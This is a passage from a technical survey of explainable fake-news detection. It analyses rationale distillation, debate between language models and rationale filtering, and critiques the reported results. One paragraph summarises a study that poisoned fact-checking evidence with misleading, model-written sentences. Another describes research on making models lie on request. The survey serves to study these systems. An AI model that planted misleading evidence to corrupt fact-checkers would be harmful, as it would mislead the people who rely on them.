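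In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, since a critic whose judgement is no better than the judge's has little to add.

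Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the lack of replies in ExplainHM may not matter much. ExplainHM's weak teacher is a bigger concern. LLaVA alone was right on 51.2% of the FHM memes, compared with 73.6% for the student without rationales, so the student was learning from a model far worse at the task. Unlike the critic, LLaVA also couldn't choose which side to argue. This kept its bias from affecting the choice, but also removed any information the choice would have given the student.

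A model that judges memes poorly can still help a student if its explanations contain useful facts, such as why a potato might be an insult. But LLaVA can only explain a reference it recognises, and prompting it to argue both sides doesn't supply missing knowledge. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ExplainHM++* that a plain debate "remains vulnerable" because it depends so heavily on the large model's own grasp of memes. Their new version retrieves other memes to strengthen the arguments on both sides.

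## Opposed rationales built on retrieved reports (L-Defense)

ExplainHM's teacher has to argue both sides from what it already knows. L-Defense, a system for judging news claims, first gives the teacher sentences from web reports that seem to support each side. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, describe three stages:

1. An extractor scores every sentence in the related reports as support for "true" and as support for "false", then keeps the top ten on each side. It is a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.
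2. The teacher receives the claim, one of the two labels and the ten sentences for that label, and writes a justification of up to 200 words. It then does the same for the other label. The teacher is either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2.
3. The student, a larger RoBERTa, reads the claim and both justifications and predicts the verdict. The user sees the justification that matches the verdict, or both if the verdict is "half".

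### The claims and the reports

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) built the two datasets in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*. RAWFC has 2,012 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, labelled true, half or false. LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims from PolitiFact, also a fact-checking site, each given one of six labels from "pants-fire" to "true".

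Each RAWFC claim comes with up to 30 reports found through Google. The dataset excludes fact-checking sites and anything published after Snopes' verdict, so a system has to work with what was online before the fact-check. The average claim has 21 reports in RAWFC and 12 in LIAR-RAW. RAWFC's "half" label covers both claims that are partly true and claims that Snopes called unproven.

### How the extractor chooses sentences

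The extractor gives each sentence a probability s⁺ that it points to "true" and a probability s⁻ that it points to "false", and the two add up to one. It also gives each sentence two weights, w⁺ for the "true" side and w⁻ for the "false" side, that measure how much the sentence matters to the claim. Each set of weights adds up to one over all the sentences.

"true" score = w⁺ × s⁺

"false" score = w⁻ × s⁻

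The ten sentences with the highest "true" scores go to one side and the ten with the highest "false" scores to the other. The claim's totals, S⁺ and S⁻, are the sums of each kind of score over all sentences.

Nobody labelled the individual sentences, so the extractor has to learn from the verdicts on whole claims:

extractor loss = γ × label loss + (1 − γ) × Σ t ln(t/S)

The label loss is the cross-entropy for a verdict predicted from the claim and its two totals. The sum covers the two sides, and t is the target for each total S. The targets are 1 for "false" and 0 for "true" when the claim is false, the reverse when it is true, and 0.5 for both when it is half-true. The constant γ balances the two parts.

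Because of this training, a sentence can get a high "true" score if similar sentences tend to accompany true claims, whether or not it supports the claim in question.

### One claim through the stages

One claim in RAWFC is that Barack Obama's administration was to blame for the shortage of N95 masks and other protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes rated it half true. The 2009 swine flu outbreak had largely emptied the federal stockpile and nobody restocked it, but the Trump administration had also ignored signs of a coming shortage.

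The table paraphrases three sentences from the reports, with invented numbers.

| Sentence | s⁺ | w⁺ | "True" score | s⁻ | w⁻ | "False" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump officials blame mismanagement under Obama | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Trump is shifting blame to a president who left three years ago | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Obama advises people to wash their hands | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

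L-Defense selected the first sentence for the "true" side and the second for the "false" side. CofCED, an earlier system by Yang and colleagues, selected the irrelevant third sentence as evidence and classified the claim as false.

ChatGPT's justification for "true" repeated the officials' accusation and added that the stockpile was far too small for a severe pandemic. Its justification for "false" was that the sentences criticised Trump for shifting the blame but contained no concrete evidence against Obama's administration. The student correctly predicted "half", so a user would see both justifications.

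However, the "false" justification, as quoted in the paper, omits Snopes' main objection, that the Trump administration also failed to act. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all the reports at once, its explanation mentioned this failure and was arguably better than L-Defense's, but it labelled the claim false, which was a worse verdict.

### The assumption behind the method

L-Defense relies on the correct side getting the more informative and sounder justification. To check this, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the justifications for RAWFC's test claims from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the rating of the justification for "false", then the rating of the one for "true".

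| Correct label | Informativeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 / 3.95 | 4.21 / 3.88 |
| Half | 3.98 / 4.28 | 4.09 / 4.10 |
| True | 3.85 / 4.46 | 3.92 / 4.45 |

The text for the correct side scores higher for both true and false claims. But its lead in informativeness is only 0.11 points for false claims, compared with 0.61 for true ones, because texts arguing for "true" tend to be more informative whatever the verdict. As with ExplainHM, a trained student can correct for a constant bias like this.

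ChatGPT's training data may also have included some of these old claims and their verdicts, which could have biased its ratings towards the side those verdicts supported. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found the same general tendency with GPT-4 as the rater, but GPT-4's ratings could have been biased in the same way.

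One example in the L-Defense paper doesn't fit the assumption well. The true claim is that lions killed and ate a suspected poacher near Kruger National Park in South Africa. The justification for "true" relied on other poaching cases, including one in which an elephant surprised three hunters. The justification for "false" rested on the fact that none of the sentences described the incident. L-Defense still predicted "true", although the "false" text was arguably sounder. The student may have used something in the claim itself.

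The assumption is most likely to fail when a true claim is new. If a shark really had swum down the motorway last night, most of the retrieved reports would be about earlier shark hoaxes, so the teacher would have almost no material to argue that the claim was true, but plenty to argue that it was false.

It can also fail when a falsehood is well supported in the reports. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) had a language model write five fluent, misleading sentences for each training claim in RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, then added them to the evidence. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW. In single runs with different settings, a trained fact-checker's F1 was 1% to 15% lower on RAWFC and 12% to 47% lower on LIAR-RAW than with clean evidence.

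The evidence for the test claims was clean, so the damage came from what the fact-checker had learned in training. Qazi and colleagues didn't test L-Defense, but its student also learns from the evidence for its training claims. If the wrong side is often better documented in that evidence, the student could learn to treat better documentation as a sign that a side is wrong.

### Results on 200 claims

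The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. FactLLaMA is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge claims, here with evidence from web searches.

| System | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, claim and all reports | 39.31 | 21.90 |
| ChatGPT, claim only | 44.43 | 25.11 |
| CofCED | 51.07 | 28.93 |
| FactLLaMA with evidence | 55.65 | 30.44 |
| L-Defense with LLaMA2 | 60.12 | 31.40 |
| L-Defense with ChatGPT | 61.20 | 30.53 |

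On RAWFC, L-Defense with ChatGPT leads FactLLaMA by 5.6 points, but the test set has only 200 claims. They are split almost evenly between the three labels, so average recall is close to accuracy. L-Defense got about 122 claims right and FactLLaMA about 111. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 11-claim difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also report L-Defense's best result from ten runs, which overstates its typical performance. In the follow-up paper, the new system's score on RAWFC had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. If L-Defense varies as much, its best run out of ten would be nearly two points above its average.

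On LIAR-RAW, the two versions lead by only 0.1 and 1.0 points. With 1,251 test claims, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so there is no clear improvement. L-Defense has fewer reports to use on this dataset, and its teacher writes rationales only for "true" and "false", while the student classifies claims into six degrees of truth.

### Evidence and arguments are both needed

Wang and colleagues tested versions of the LLaMA2 system on RAWFC. The last column is calculated from the average recall.

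| Version | Macro-F1 | Correct, of 200 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.12 | 120 |
| Justifications from random sentences | 56.35 | 113 |
| Teacher not told which label to justify | 55.98 | 112 |
| Justifications without evidence | 52.51 | 105 |
| Evidence without justifications | 51.83 | 104 |
| Extractor's own verdict | 50.69 | 102 |
| ChatGPT in place of the trained student | 29.71 | 78 |

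Opposed arguments without evidence led to only about three more correct answers than the extractor's own verdict, which doesn't use a large language model. FactLLaMA, trained on the claims alone, scored 53.76, slightly higher than L-Defense with justifications but no evidence.

Evidence alone added about two correct answers, while evidence and justifications together added 18. The teacher probably helps by condensing the evidence into two texts that the student can compare. However, RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, so some of the 20 sentences may have been cut off in the version without justifications.

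Random sentences provided about half of the benefit of evidence. Using the extractor to choose sentences instead produced only about seven more correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the system's errors to poor evidence. One example is a half-true claim that Apple deliberately slows down old iPhones. The extractor found nothing about ageing batteries, the real reason for the slowdown, and L-Defense classified the claim as false.

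The biggest drop came from replacing the trained student with ChatGPT. ChatGPT got about 97 claims right from the claim alone but only 78 after reading the justifications for both sides. Some untrained judges in the debate experiments described earlier also did worse after hearing both sides.

None of these versions gives the student a single explanation, so they don't show whether two are necessary. The follow-up system, G-Defense, provides that comparison. It splits a claim into smaller ones and retrieves five sentences for each. GPT-3.5 uses the same five sentences to write one argument for "true" and one for "false", and a trained student classifies the whole claim. Wang and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 64.31 on RAWFC and 31.55 on LIAR-RAW, averaged over three runs.

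In the L-Defense ablation on RAWFC, the full system scored 65.65. When GPT-3.5 wrote one explanation of its own choosing instead of two opposed ones, the score fell to 55.94, or about 19 fewer correct answers. Removing the evidence but keeping both sides lowered it to 55.76. On LIAR-RAW, each change lowered the score by a little under three points.

This is better evidence for opposed rationales than ExplainHM's ablations, because the drop on RAWFC is about twice its standard error. But the ablation changes two things at once. It removes one of the student's arguments, and it lets GPT-3.5's bias influence the argument that remains.

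### Whether the explanations help people

Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge 30 RAWFC claims, first from the claim alone and then with L-Defense's explanation. They report that the explanations markedly reduced errors. As in ExplainHM's test, some of the improvement may come from judging each claim a second time. The test also had no group that read another system's explanations.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with five people and added G-Defense's explanations. Both systems' explanations reduced errors, and G-Defense's reduced them slightly more. The five people also rated the quality of the explanations. They agreed much less on the scores than on which system was better. Agreement on the scores was 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was and at most 0.13 for informativeness, soundness and readability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

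As with ExplainHM, a user who sees only the argument for the chosen side can be misled when the verdict is wrong, and L-Defense is wrong on about two in five RAWFC claims. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes a controlled study of ED2D, a system in which language models debate using retrieved evidence. ED2D's explanations were as persuasive as fact-checks written by experts, but the paper warns that they can also persuade people of the wrong answer when ED2D is wrong.

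### Debate without a trained student

*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) uses language models for both the arguing and the judging, with no trained student. Of its 14 copies of GPT-4o, four argue that an item is real, four argue that it is fake, and six act as judges. The debaters go through opening statements, rebuttals, a free exchange and closing statements. One judge then summarises the debate, and the other five each score both sides on one criterion: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. Each of these five judges divides seven points between the sides, so the total is 35 and a tie is impossible.

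In one debate about whether strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the "real" side relied on anecdotes and a misquoted doctor. The "fake" side cited the alcohol concentrations that kill the virus, and won by 25 points to 10. The models can't look anything up, so the evidence they cite comes from memory and may be invented.

The table shows F1 scores (%) on Weibo21 (the Chinese posts also used to test ARG) and on a set of 932 English news items.

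| Method | Weibo21 | English news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 67.28 | 67.09 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 74.02 | 73.07 |
| Two debaters and one judge | 76.52 | 74.97 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 81.97 | 81.94 |

The gains are too large to be chance, but Debate-to-Detect uses far more computation than generating a single answer. Han and colleagues don't compare it with a majority vote over many separate GPT-4o answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the debate.

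They had also removed about 16% of the Weibo21 posts because they were the longest or too vague to check. Including those posts lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.8%. The precision and recall reported with them included imply a macro-F1 of about 0.786, almost the same as ARG's 0.784 on a different selection of posts. ARG used a trained BERT and two rationales from the much weaker GPT-3.5.

Memorised answers don't explain the results. On 596 Chinese news items published after GPT-4o's training data ended, Debate-to-Detect was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a direct answer.

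On the English news, changing the model had a larger effect at the judging stage than at any other stage, including the debate. Using GPT-3.5 for judging alone lowered F1 by 6.9 points, and using the stronger GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0. This fits the L-Defense ablation, where the arguments did little to help an untrained ChatGPT.

Smaller models have had mixed results without training. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu, 2025) describes a panel of five models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, entered in a competition to classify tweets about science. The models discussed each tweet until they agreed or ran out of rounds. The panel came first of ten at spotting references to studies, but eighth for scientific claims and ninth for mentions of scientific entities, such as universities or scientists.

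## Training on rationales known to be wrong (NRFE and CoPeD)

ExplainHM and L-Defense give the student arguments for both sides and leave it to work out which is wrong. An engineer with labelled training data already knows which argument is wrong and can use it as a bad example. NRFE trains a network to distinguish misleading explanations of news items from sound ones, and CoPeD trains a student to correct faulty rationales.

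### How NRFE gets misleading explanations

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, proposed using a model's false explanations as negative examples for a fake-news detector. Their teacher, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, processes each training item in three steps:

1. It rates the item's credibility from 0 (fake) to 100 (real).
2. It receives the true label, writes a sound explanation, and rates the item again in light of that explanation.
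3. It does the same with a misleading explanation.

A sound explanation should move the score towards the true label, and a misleading one should move it away. If the score moves the wrong way, Llama 3 rewrites its explanation, up to a maximum number of attempts. Suppose it first gives the false shark post a score of 40. A sound explanation that mentions earlier shark hoaxes would pass if it lowered the score to 15, and a misleading one that cites a made-up confirmation from the weather service would pass if it raised the score to 65.

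The checks are loose. A misleading explanation can pass by raising the score from 40 to 41, because it doesn't have to push the score past 50. Zhang and colleagues say that a sound explanation must move the score in the right direction and leave it on the correct side of 50, but the algorithm in their paper stops as soon as either condition holds. A "sound" explanation that raised a fake item's score from 20 to 45 would therefore pass. Llama 3 also both writes and scores the explanations, and it classified only 77% of the items in one of the test sets correctly.

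Nothing in this procedure requires a misleading explanation to contain a false statement. Llama 3 could also mislead by choosing true but irrelevant facts.

### Pulling one explanation closer and pushing the other away

NRFE uses one BERT model to turn the news into a list of numbers and another to do the same for an explanation. Training raises the cosine similarity between the news and the sound explanation and lowers it for the misleading one:

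loss for a sound explanation = 1 − cos(news, explanation)

loss for a misleading explanation = max(0, cos(news, explanation) − d)

The margin d is the highest similarity a misleading explanation can have without a penalty. The paper doesn't give a value for d, so suppose it is 0.2, and that each list has only two numbers.

| Text | Numbers | Similarity to the news | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | (3, 4) | – | – |
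| Sound explanation | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Misleading explanation | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both explanations start out close to the news because they discuss the same post, so most of the loss comes from the misleading one. If training moves that explanation to (4, −3), its similarity to the news falls to 0. This is below the margin, so the explanation adds no loss and training stops pushing it away from the news.

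NRFE adds three losses of this kind. One compares the news with the explanation itself. The other two use cross-attention, as in ARG, to mix the two texts. Of these, one compares the news with a version of itself guided by the explanation, and the other compares the news with a version of the explanation guided by the news.

The two explanations usually support opposite labels, so training a model to identify the sound one is mostly more training on the true labels, as with ARG's usefulness evaluator.

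NRFE then learns to classify each news item using both the item itself and the sound explanation. That explanation was written to fit the true label, so testing NRFE with it would leak the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second model, NRFE-D, which reads only the news. It starts with NRFE's news encoder and learns to predict the true labels and to imitate the combined list of numbers from which NRFE predicts a label.

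This list includes the numbers for the sound explanation, so it probably reveals the label too. Learning to imitate it may partly repeat the training on labels, much like learning to write the rationales in Mr.Harm.

### NRFE-D's lead and what it doesn't isolate

The table gives accuracy on three datasets. MUSER, a detector designed to retrieve evidence, was the strongest of the three specialised systems in the comparison.

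| System | PolitiFact | Twitter-15 | Twitter-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no training | 0.769 | 0.709 | 0.771 |
| BERT | 0.825 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| MUSER | 0.846 | 0.952 | 0.938 |
| NRFE-D | 0.857 | 0.958 | 0.971 |

NRFE-D beats BERT by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points and MUSER by 0.6 to 3.3. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the test sets or the variation between training runs. If the Twitter-15 test set had 300 items, the 0.6-point lead there would amount to about two items.

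The comparison may also have put MUSER at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues say that every system received only the news content, which, taken literally, means that MUSER ran without retrieved evidence. They didn't compare NRFE-D with ARG-D, the system most similar to it.

The original Twitter datasets have four labels: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. Zhang and colleagues say they counted non-rumours and false rumours as true, and true and unverified rumours as false. A detector trained that way would learn to call debunked rumours true. This description may be mistaken, because Llama 3 agreed with the labels in more than 70% of cases without any training on them.

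Zhang and colleagues removed one or two of NRFE-D's three losses at a time, and every reduced version did worse than the full one. But each loss covers both explanations, so dropping it removes both the pull towards the sound explanation and the push away from the misleading one. On PolitiFact and Twitter-15, removing two particular losses also reduced performance less than removing any single loss, which is hard to explain if each loss makes its own contribution.

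None of these versions removes only the misleading explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they help. A fair test would replace them with sound explanations of other news items, which would still give the network something to push away but contain no deliberate falsehoods.

### Whether requested falsehoods resemble spontaneous ones

Zhang and colleagues call the misleading explanations hallucinations, but Llama 3 wrote them on request. In ordinary use, a teacher model makes false statements without being asked to, and a student model trained to recognise requested falsehoods might miss these.

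Lies told on request and ordinary errors seem to have different causes inside a model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small Llama model to lie in answer to questions it normally got right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, the lies fell to about the normal rate of hallucination. Lying on request therefore depends on a few components that ordinary errors don't seem to need. However, NRFE uses only the text, which can still be similar in both cases.

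Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinations that a model wrote on request, and it reached an F1 score of 99.6%. The same kind of detector scored only 66% to 69% on two datasets of spontaneous hallucinations.

That gap probably overstates the difference. HaluEval has 20,000 examples, half of them hallucinations, and the typical source text is about 320 characters long. The other two datasets have about 1,000 and 3,200 examples, roughly a third of them hallucinations, with source texts several times as long. These differences make HaluEval easier. Training a detector on requested hallucinations and testing it on spontaneous ones would be more informative. In *Mycelium*, a review of such datasets, Belikova and Rykov (2026) also warn that success on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily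 carry over to natural ones.

An engineer can also collect a teacher's mistakes by asking it for a verdict without revealing the label and keeping the rationales that reach the wrong verdict. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*, used both sources. Their method, EDIT, trains a student on pairs of rationales that follow similar steps but reach different answers. When GPT-3.5 got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it write a corrected rationale.

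When GPT-3.5 got a question right, a wrong version of its rationale was needed for training. Suggesting a wrong answer rarely worked, because GPT-3.5 usually ignored the suggestion and reasoned correctly. Showing it examples of its own mistakes next to the corrections, then asking for a similar mistake, worked better.

EDIT first trains the student on the correct rationales. It then finds the words that differ within each pair, about 4.7% of the text, and trains the student to make the correct version's words more likely and the wrong version's less likely. Average accuracy over five tests was 46.4% with 1,402 pairs based on GPT-3.5's own mistakes and 46.1% with 3,805 pairs based on requested mistakes. GPT-3.5's own mistakes may be more useful per example, but Dai and colleagues didn't test a smaller set of requested ones, which might have done just as well.

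### What the wrong version adds

EDIT's ablations include the comparison that NRFE lacks. The table gives the student's average accuracy on the same five tests after training with different parts of the second stage.

| Words used in the second stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3% |
| From wrong rationales only | 44.3% |
| From correct rationales only | 45.0% |
| From both | 46.5% |

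The wrong rationales added nothing by themselves, but they added 1.5 points when the student also learned from the correct ones, which is about twice the standard error for tests of this size. The student seems to benefit from the contrast between the correct and wrong rationales in a pair.

Treating wrong rationales as ordinary targets worked less well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Imitation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024), the student learned to write them out in full, with a marker on the question identifying them as counterfactual. Adding these wrong rationales to the correct and corrected ones lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 54.8% on the kinds of question used in training, and raised it slightly on other kinds, from 40.5% to 41.1%.

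Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, got a more surprising result without a marker. They trained students on a teacher's solutions to maths problems, using either only solutions with right answers or only solutions with wrong answers. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 53.5% on maths tests either way. On tests of general reasoning, it scored 66.2% after training on the wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on the right ones.

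Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions often contain valid steps and are more varied, which stops the student from learning narrow shortcuts. But it isn't clear that most of the solutions were wrong. When another model sorted the 3,660 maths failures by type of error, 2,599 (71%) went into a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests that the marking was often at fault. For training questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that category covered only 23% of the failures. The advantage of wrong solutions outside the training subject was also much smaller with MMLU, at 1.4 to 2.0 points on average.

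### CoPeD's two tasks

CoPeD comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, by Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), who reused Dai and colleagues' prompts. GPT-3.5 supplies a correct and an erroneous rationale for each question. "Correct" means only that the rationale ends in the right answer. The student then trains on two tasks:

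1. It reads the question and writes the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer.
2. It reads the question, the erroneous rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct rationale.

total loss = (1 − α) × answer-task loss + α × correction loss

Xie and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the tasks equal weight. The erroneous rationale appears only as input, as in SCOTT's counterfactual training, but CoPeD's student learns to replace it rather than follow it to a wrong answer.

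A rationale that ends in the right answer can still be poor, so CoPeD also weights the examples in the answer task. If R is the student's loss on a rationale and A its loss on the answer that follows, the example's weight is proportional to

exp(−(R + A + |R − A|) / τ)

The weights within a batch add up to one, and a larger τ makes them more equal. Xie and colleagues intend R + A to measure an example's overall reliability and |R − A| to measure how well its rationale and answer fit together. But R + A + |R − A| is twice the larger of R and A, so the smaller loss has no effect. In this invented batch of three examples, τ is 5, the value used for most of the students.

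| Rationale | R | A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the right answer very likely | 1.0 | 0.2 | 41% |
| Makes the right answer fairly likely | 1.0 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Makes the right answer unlikely | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18% |

The formula gives less weight to the rationale that points away from the right answer, but it treats the other two alike. A low value of A also doesn't prove that the rationale supports the answer, because the student may be able to answer from the question alone. Comparing A with and without the rationale would measure support better.

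### CoPeD inside and outside its training distribution

Xie and colleagues trained the students on four-fifths of BIG-Bench Hard and kept the rest for testing. BIG-Bench Hard has 27 tasks, including logic puzzles, arithmetic and sorting words. They also tested the students on unfamiliar material, using 61 other BIG-Bench tasks, a collection of human exams called AGIEval, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The "outside" columns give the average accuracy on these four tests. CasCoD is an earlier method that trains the rationale and the answer as two linked steps.

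| Training | LLaMA2-7B, inside | LLaMA2-7B, outside | Mistral-7B, inside | Mistral-7B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 58.5% | 40.7% | 72.5% | 48.9% |
| CasCoD | 60.2% | 47.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| Weighting only | 60.9% | 46.6% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| Correction task only | 63.1% | 49.1% | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| CoPeD (both) | 69.8% | 48.7% | 75.2% | 57.7% |

The correction task alone raised LLaMA2's accuracy by 4.6 points on questions from the training distribution and by 8.4 points on questions outside it. Some of the in-distribution gain may come from having more training examples, since repeating the correct data in *Beyond Imitation* raised in-distribution accuracy by 5.2 points. Repetition made almost no difference out of distribution, so more training is unlikely to explain the 8.4-point gain, which is the best evidence for CoPeD. With Mistral, however, CasCoD did better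 than CoPeD out of distribution without using any wrong rationales.

The weighting is harder to assess. Adding it to the correction task raised LLaMA2's accuracy on the inside test questions by 6.7 points but slightly lowered it on the outside ones, and it raised Mistral's accuracy on the inside questions by only 0.8 points. Xie and colleagues report LLaMA2's scores on the inside questions for five values of τ. The scores ranged from 64.8% to 69.8%, and the main results use the highest. If they chose τ from these scores, the 69.8% is somewhat inflated.

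Without the correction task, weighting by only the sum in the formula scored 60.2%, only the difference 59.8%, and the full formula 60.9%, compared with 58.5% for equal weights. The inside test has about 1,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points and the three versions are indistinguishable.

In another ablation, the student had to output nothing when it received an erroneous rationale. It did worse than the student that wrote corrections, so practicing corrections seems to help.

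CoPeD also improved the rationales. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each of LLaMA2's rationales supported the answer LLaMA2 gave. On average, they judged that 81.2% did after training with CoPeD, compared with 74.2% after ordinary distillation. The share that supported the correct answer rose from 59.3% to 70.2%.

### Recognising an error and repairing it

CoPeD's training data always marks the wrong rationale, so the student practises correcting errors but not detecting them. Xie and colleagues also trained a version that had to decide for itself whether its rationale was wrong and, if so, correct it. This made no significant difference to accuracy, and they concluded that the student was "almost incapable" of checking its own reasoning.

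They then tested repair separately by telling the student which of its answers were wrong. It corrected 15% to 30% of them. On a four-option question, guessing among the three remaining options would do better, succeeding a third of the time, though guessing would do worse on the tasks that have many more options or none. The student received this message only when it was wrong, so the test doesn't show how many right answers it would have spoiled if told by mistake that they were wrong.

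NRFE's network learns to recognize which of two explanations fits a news item, but not to correct the wrong one. NRFE-D receives no explanations when in use, so it cannot apply that skill. Neither system therefore decides how far to trust a new rationale that may be wrong, as ARG attempts to do.

Correcting rationales is also harder for news than for the puzzles in CoPeD's tests, because a post rarely contains the facts needed to correct a false claim about it. A student model trained to replace every faulty claim with a confident correction might start to produce false corrections.

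## Filtering rationales step by step (LonsRex)

Most engineers who train on rationales have a teacher model answer each question without seeing the label, then keep its rationale only if the final answer is right. *STaR* (2022), a method in which a model trains on its own successful explanations, made this filter popular. *STaR* also warned that the filter lets many poor rationales through when questions have only two possible answers.

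Suppose a teacher reasons soundly about 60% of posts and gets all of those right, but guesses on the other 40% and makes up its reasons. With two labels, half of the guesses are right. The filter then keeps 20 made-up rationales for every 60 sound ones, so a quarter of the rationales in the training set are made up. If the answers were numbers, the filter would remove almost all the made-up rationales, because few guesses would be right.

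A right answer is also weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a medical model learned from rationales that a teacher had written for correct answers. The model answered 784 exam questions correctly both before and after this training, but on those questions the share of its steps that another model judged to contain a factual error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter that checks only answers would have kept its rationales for all of them. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a 6,945-token program that passed its tests although most of the text was unrelated code for Android phones. A clean solution to the same task took 114 tokens.

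Lee and colleagues divided the 935 maths solutions written towards a known answer by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. All had passed the filter, but a student trained on the solutions where the answer appeared that early scored 64.2%, while one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on solutions to the same two groups of problems, written without the answer, scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the gap.

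The filter can also discard the valid steps in wrong solutions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 reasoning traces worked better than training on the 421 with correct answers, though the full set was more than twice as large.

### Removing one step at a time

LonsRex, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, scores the steps of rationales about news and social media claims. A language model reads the claim and the rationale, and the method records the probability it gives to the teacher's verdict. It then removes one step and records the probability again:

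step score = ln P(verdict | claim, whole rationale) − ln P(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

Suppose a rationale for calling the shark post false has three steps, and the model gives "false" a probability of 90% after reading all of them. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance of "false" without it | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| The same story went round after earlier storms | 60% | 0.41 |
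| The weather service has denied the sighting | 75% | 0.18 |
| Sharks do live off this coast | 95% | −0.05 |

Wang and colleagues applied this to rationales from two Qwen3 models, using a smaller Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to score the steps. In rationales with correct verdicts, 42.85% of the steps had negative scores, meaning they lowered the scoring model's confidence in the verdict. But most scores were close to zero, and a step with no real effect will score slightly below zero about half the time. The figure is therefore better evidence of steps that have no effect than of harmful ones. Some negative steps are also useful, since a fair rationale should mention evidence against its verdict, such as sharks living nearby.

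In rationales with wrong verdicts, 41.55% of the steps had negative scores, which means they pushed the model towards the right label. The two percentages are nearly the same, which suggests that the correct-answer filter does little to remove idle steps.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-scoring steps a rationale needed to support its verdict without the others. Two were enough for about 2.8% of the rationales with correct verdicts, and four or fewer for 12.9%, although a typical rationale had more than ten. The printed test may be too strict. It requires

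ln P(verdict | claim, best steps) ≥ 0.99 × ln P(verdict | claim, whole rationale)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by 0.99 raises it. If the whole rationale gives a probability of 90%, the best steps must give at least 90.1%. The formula was presumably meant to allow a small shortfall, which would have let more rationales pass.

Removing one step at a time also undervalues repeated evidence. If two steps mention the earlier hoaxes, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores.

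### From step scores to whole rationales

LonsRex first discards rationales with wrong verdicts, broken formatting or excessive length. It then calculates a necessity score by multiplying the average step score (or zero if the average is negative) by the share of steps with non-negative scores. In the example, the average is 0.18 and two of the three steps have non-negative scores, so the necessity score is 0.12.

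Next comes sufficiency, which compares the three best steps with the whole rationale:

sufficiency = ln P(verdict | claim, best three steps) − ln P(verdict | claim, whole rationale)

self-attribution = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

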